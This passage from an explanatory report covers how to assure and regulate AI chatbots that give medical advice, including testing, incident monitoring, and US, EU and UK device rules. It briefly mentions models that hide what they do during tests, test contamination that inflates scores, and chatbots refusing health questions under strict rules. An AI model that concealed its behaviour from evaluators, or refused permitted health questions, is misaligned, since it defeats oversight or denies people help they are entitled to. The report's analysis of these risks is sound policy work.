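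Volunteers also know they are not ill. The clinics could next run the assistant with real patients while a nurse reads each conversation before any advice goes out, as a doctor did in real time in the Boston study. That protects patients and shows what the assistant would have told them. Few of those patients will have an emergency, though, so establishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 will take much longer than testing the questions and the handover.

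### Incidents and model changes

Once the assistant is in use, the clinics need a way for patients and staff to report harm. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, since patients who end up in hospital may never connect their illness getting worse with the chat, and those who die cannot report anything. If one missed emergency in ten leads to a report, 3,000 emergencies without a report would show only that the assistant misses fewer than about 1 in 100.

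Reports are more useful for discovering causes. A single missed ectopic pregnancy could show that patients misunderstand the question about their last period, and the clinics should then reopen that defeater. To estimate the rate, the clinics could check which patients went to hospital within a few days of receiving home-care advice. Lee and colleagues discuss proposals to tie each safety claim to live measurements of this kind, so that a bad trend automatically calls that claim into question.

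This evidence accumulates slowly. If the clinics handled 20,000 conversations about abdominal pain a year and 2% were emergencies, they would need seven and a half years to observe 3,000 emergencies. The model would change in that time. The newest model in OpenAI's published health results was GPT-5.4 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may also change a model without notice, whereas aircraft software stays frozen once regulators certify it.

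The clinics should therefore use a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one, and keep it until a replacement passes the same tests. They should also repeat the tests after any change to the assistant's instructions or reference material, since Wind and colleagues found that deployment mattered so much. Retraining needs testing too, even when it is a safety measure, because each retrained version could fail in new ways. Aftab's safety case calls for retraining the language software at least quarterly, or when its accuracy in use drops by more than 3%.

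Reusing test cases is reasonable only if they stay secret. When Wu and colleagues deliberately trained two models on NOHARM's public cases, the models scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. Developers can spoil a test in the same way by adjusting the assistant's instructions until it passes. They then need fresh cases, because the old ones no longer show how the assistant will handle new patients.

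Some evidence remains valid when the model changes. Aftab divides the safety case into modules so that changing one component does not require rewriting the whole case. For the clinics, tests showing that the form presents every question and measurements of the nurse's response times would still apply with a new model. This is another reason to give the most important checks to ordinary software and staff.

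### Arguing for a model with no fixed use

An assurance case needs a stated use, but developers sell general-purpose models without one. Habli and colleagues write that this conflicts with the long-established principle that safety depends on context. They say that AI companies have instead built safety arguments around dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Even a fully successful argument of that kind doesn't show whether the model will ask a woman with stomach pain about her last period.

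They propose dividing the work. The developer should show that the model doesn't have behaviors that would be worrying no matter how it is used, such as hiding what it does during tests. Whoever builds a product on the model should then assess its safety for the particular use. The clinics in the worked example can do this because they know who their patients are, which complaint the assistant handles and when a nurse is available.

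That is a good answer for the clinics, but patients do not always stay within a product's stated use, as the Boston study showed. Habli and colleagues therefore require an argument for what happens outside the intended conditions as well as within them. If a patient using the abdominal pain assistant mentions chest pain, the assistant should hand over to the nurse, and the clinics need to test that it does. The clinics also depend on a supplier whose training data and methods they cannot inspect, so they may not know which kinds of cases to worry about.

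The answer also doesn't help people who use ChatGPT directly, without a clinic. OpenAI makes both the model and the product, and it could still choose a specific use, such as adults asking about new symptoms, and make an assurance case for it. OpenAI already counts how many people ask about health, so it cannot treat this use as unforeseeable. Stating that the product is not for diagnosis doesn't change how those people use it.

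Such an argument would be much harder to make than the clinics' because the list of facts to establish would have to cover every complaint, and no nurse would be available. Even a small failure rate would affect many people. If one in 1,000 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week had an emergency with a vital fact missing, and ChatGPT wrongly reassured one in 1,000 of those, about 300 people a week would receive dangerous advice. Some of them might have fared no better without ChatGPT, so the company would also need to show what people would otherwise have done. At that rate, it would have 3,000 such emergencies to study in under two hours, but it would seldom learn what happened to the patients afterward.

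## What do present rules require of general-purpose models that give medical advice?

Medical device law can require a company to show that a product is safe before selling it, but only if the product is a medical device. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, that depends mainly on the product's *intended purpose* ("intended use" in US law), meaning the use its maker has in mind for it. Software sold to tell patients whether to go to hospital is a device, but a chatbot sold for general use may not be, even if it gives a woman with stomach pain the same advice.

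The rule suits most products. A ruler doesn't become a medical device when a doctor measures a mole with it, and its maker could hardly have tested it for every possible use. The rule suits chatbots less well, because a developer can see what people ask and train the model to answer those questions better.

### Disclaimers and actual use

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, it described the product as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Yet the company's January report featured ChatGPT's warning that the woman in Indonesia might be having a stroke. OpenAI also publishes its models' scores on medical tests, and many people use chatbots to diagnose symptoms.

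*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), written by two students and published by the Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the disclaimer does not settle whether a product is a medical device under US law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can infer a product's intended use from its design, its distribution and what the company knows about how customers use it. The students argue that if OpenAI does not stop ChatGPT Health from answering diagnostic questions, that is a feature of the design.

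This argument would cover many products, including search engines, which also answer questions about symptoms, as their owners know. It is stronger for ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI built it for health questions and invited users to connect their records to it. But ChatGPT can now use those records in any conversation, so the health product is less distinct from the general one. When the students wrote in May 2026, the FDA was not regulating such chatbots.

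ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. According to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*, ECRI said that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar models are neither designed nor regulated for healthcare. The claim that they are not designed for healthcare has become harder to defend since OpenAI and Anthropic launched their health products.

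### Advice to clinicians and advice to patients in the United States

In 2016 Congress removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list four that are fairly simple: software for running a health facility, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying data. The fifth is *clinical decision support*, which helps with decisions about a patient's care. It escapes regulation only if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

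1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitors.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The third condition separates advice to clinicians from advice to patients. If a maker intends its software to give recommendations to patients or their caregivers, the FDA considers it a device. The same list of possible causes of stomach pain could therefore be exempt on a doctor's screen and count as a device on the patient's phone. (The FDA may still decide, under other policies, not to enforce its requirements for some patient software.)

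A patient-facing product can also avoid regulation by qualifying as a wellness product. In *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA states that it does not intend to examine low-risk products that only encourage healthy habits. The table gives some of the FDA's examples from the two documents.

| What the software does | For whom | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, based on guidelines | Clinician | Not a device, if the clinician can check the basis |
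| Names a single diagnosis because the others are highly improbable | Clinician | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Recommends a type of care for chronic low back pain | Clinician | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Recommends a type of care for back pain after an injury | Clinician | Regulated device |
| Raises an alarm about a possible stroke or sepsis | Clinician | Regulated device |
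| Calculates an insulin dose | Patient | Regulated device |
| Encourages sleep and a balanced diet to help people live well with type 2 diabetes | Anyone | Does not intend to examine it |

The general answer about indigestion, rest and painkillers would not qualify as wellness advice, because it names conditions and recommends treatment. The legal exemption for wellness products can also reward vagueness. A product that measures something such as heart rate may suggest that a professional's evaluation could be helpful, but it must not name a disease or recommend treatment in that notice. A chatbot that followed the same rule for symptoms could tell the woman to consider seeing a doctor, but not that she might have an ectopic pregnancy, which is why she should go quickly.

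### Missing facts and urgent decisions

The fourth condition for clinical software comes closest to addressing incomplete cases. The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling identify the information the software needs, and that the output show the clinician what is unknown, including missing or corrupted data. In the kidney disease example, the output shows whether any data expected from the patient's record were missing.

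This is easy enough for software with a fixed list of inputs, but a general-purpose model has no such list. Given a message about stomach pain, it would have to work out that the date of the last period was missing and that it mattered. Tests have found models unreliable at this. The guidance does not call for developers to test their software on incomplete cases. It is also not binding, and the FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation.

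The exemption does not cover urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act at once has too little time to check the software's reasoning and is more likely to over-rely on it. This boundary is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because a doctor can ask about chronic back pain and then, in the same chat, about a suspected ectopic pregnancy. One product could therefore move in and out of the exemption from message to message.

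The FDA is lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. In the agency's example, software may give one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This is risky because an improbable cause can still determine the right advice, as in the invented headache example. The clinician must still review the output, and urgent decisions are excluded, but neither safeguard helps much if the clinician forgot to record the fact that made the alternative likely.

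*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether two popular models would give advice of the kind the FDA regulates. The models readily did so across a range of scenarios. According to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, they did so even when the researchers told them not to, and most often in simulated emergencies. The models are now old, but the study shows why a developer cannot assume that a prompt instruction will keep a product outside the definition of a device.

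"Device-like" advice can be correct. Telling someone who has fainted in early pregnancy to call an ambulance is the right advice, and it is also a specific, urgent directive. A model that followed an instruction to avoid such directives might be more dangerous, even if it were less device-like. Weissman and colleagues conclude that models need regulation if hospitals or companies formally deploy them for clinical use, which leaves open what to do about people who consult them informally.

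### What the FDA is considering

The FDA issued the two guidance documents in January 2026 without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of that size. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said the documents would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The clinical guidance mentions AI techniques only in passing, and the agency has since taken up generative AI separately.

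The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the agency but cannot make rules, had already met twice on generative AI devices. In November 2024 it discussed how to evaluate the devices before sale, weigh their benefits and risks, and monitor them after sale, as Medtech Insight's *Generative AI Devices The Focus Of First FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee* reports. A year later it considered mental health products. Experts at that meeting called for distinguishing devices that people obtain directly from those that a clinician prescribes and oversees, and for a clearer line between devices and wellness products, according to Mondaq's *FDA seeks guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI considerations*.

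In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that would rate the risk of a generative AI function on two scales. One scale runs from giving information to acting without a human, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A chatbot that tells patients whether to go to hospital could score high on the second scale even though it only gives advice. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the discussion paper does not settle which functions are devices.

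Two ideas in the paper bear on incomplete cases. The FDA would have manufacturers evaluate the finished device, not just the general-purpose model inside it, which is sensible given how much instructions and interfaces affect safety. The paper also describes what Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, calls a "competency-based approach". This approach could detect dangerous general answers if the tests withheld important facts and let the device ask for them.

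The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold if the company monitors it closely afterward. For missed emergencies, monitoring would not justify that added uncertainty unless the company can find out what happened to its users.

Nothing in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a requirement yet. The paper describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

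### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a product's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in its clinical evaluation. Advertising a medical use can therefore override a disclaimer, but customers' behavior alone matters less than it can in the US. Under the regulation's preamble, general-purpose software is not a device, even when people use it in healthcare.

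If a company sells software to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the EU places it in at least class IIa. If those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the highest class. An independent body must assess software in any of these classes. The chat assistant for abdominal pain in the worked example would need this assessment, but ChatGPT might not, even if it gave the same woman the same advice. EU law does not distinguish as sharply as the FDA does between software for patients and software for clinicians.

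*Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* examines the difficulty this creates for companies that adapt a general-purpose model to a medical task. They must make claims about the safety and performance of a system that someone else trained for other purposes.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices that contain AI and need an independent assessment, as well as systems for emergency patient triage, which the Act lists separately. Developers must manage the risks of foreseeable misuse and make these systems as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from dealing with people, a description that fits a patient leaving out a symptom.

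As passed, the Act applies these high-risk duties to triage systems from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. On either timetable, medical devices do not yet have to meet the duties in December 2026. New emergency triage systems have had to meet them since August 2026 unless the postponement took effect first.

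The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks to society. These rules do not require developers to check whether a model asks a patient about pregnancy.

Neither EU law requires a test on incomplete cases. An assessor could reasonably ask the manufacturer of a regulated device for one, because a manufacturer that ignored missing facts would have trouble showing that it had dealt with foreseeable misuse. No assessor reviews a general-purpose chatbot that has no stated medical purpose.

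### The United Kingdom

Under British device law, which dates from 2002, whether a product is a medical device also depends on its intended purpose. (Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.) The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said in 2023 that a language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer directs it only at general purposes and makes no medical claims for it. If the developer adapts the model for a medical purpose, or claims that it can serve one, it probably is a device. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

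England's National Health Service (NHS) also has two clinical safety standards, which cover health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organization that deploys the software, such as a hospital. Each must appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer and write a safety case for its part of the work.

The manufacturer and the hospital must each keep their own *hazard log*, a running record of what could harm patients, how serious and likely each harm is, and what controls are in place. The hospital cannot rely on the manufacturer's log alone, because some hazards depend on local conditions, such as whether a nurse is on duty to take over a case. A company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model counts as the manufacturer and has to log the hazards that come from the model.

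These standards come closer than the other rules to requiring a test on incomplete cases in practice, although they do not prescribe one either. Once a safety officer recognizes that an assistant might reassure a patient while an important fact is unknown, the hazard goes into the log, and someone has to show that the controls work. But the standards apply only when there is a formal decision to supply and deploy the software. When a patient at home asks ChatGPT about stomach pain, there is no deploying organization, and nobody has to keep a log.

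### Access or testing first

The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model developers and hospitals, supported rating risk on two scales. It warned that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also asked the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition.

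The concern about access is reasonable. If answering any question about symptoms made a chatbot a regulated device, developers might make their models refuse such questions, and someone with a worrying symptom at night could lose the only advice available. Without such advice, the woman in Indonesia might not have measured her blood pressure. Regulators who considered only the harm from bad answers would overlook these losses.

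Bean and colleagues want developers to test chatbots with real users before release. In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argue that models which act like therapists need stronger safeguards, and point to documented harms, including suicides. They base their argument on how a model behaves, whereas present law starts from its maker's intentions.

Developers could test models before release without withholding health information from users. A developer could measure how often its model reassures people when the missing facts would make the case an emergency, then publish the results, without going through full device approval. This would still cost money and delay some releases, especially if every new version needed thousands of fresh cases. Regulators would also have to decide what failure rate is acceptable, and a strict limit could lead models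 to refuse health questions again.

People also disagree about who should do the testing. Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A clinic could not easily test every new version of a model on thousands of cases. It does have to remain responsible for how quickly its nurses respond to a handover, as it is under the English standards, because a developer cannot know this for each clinic.
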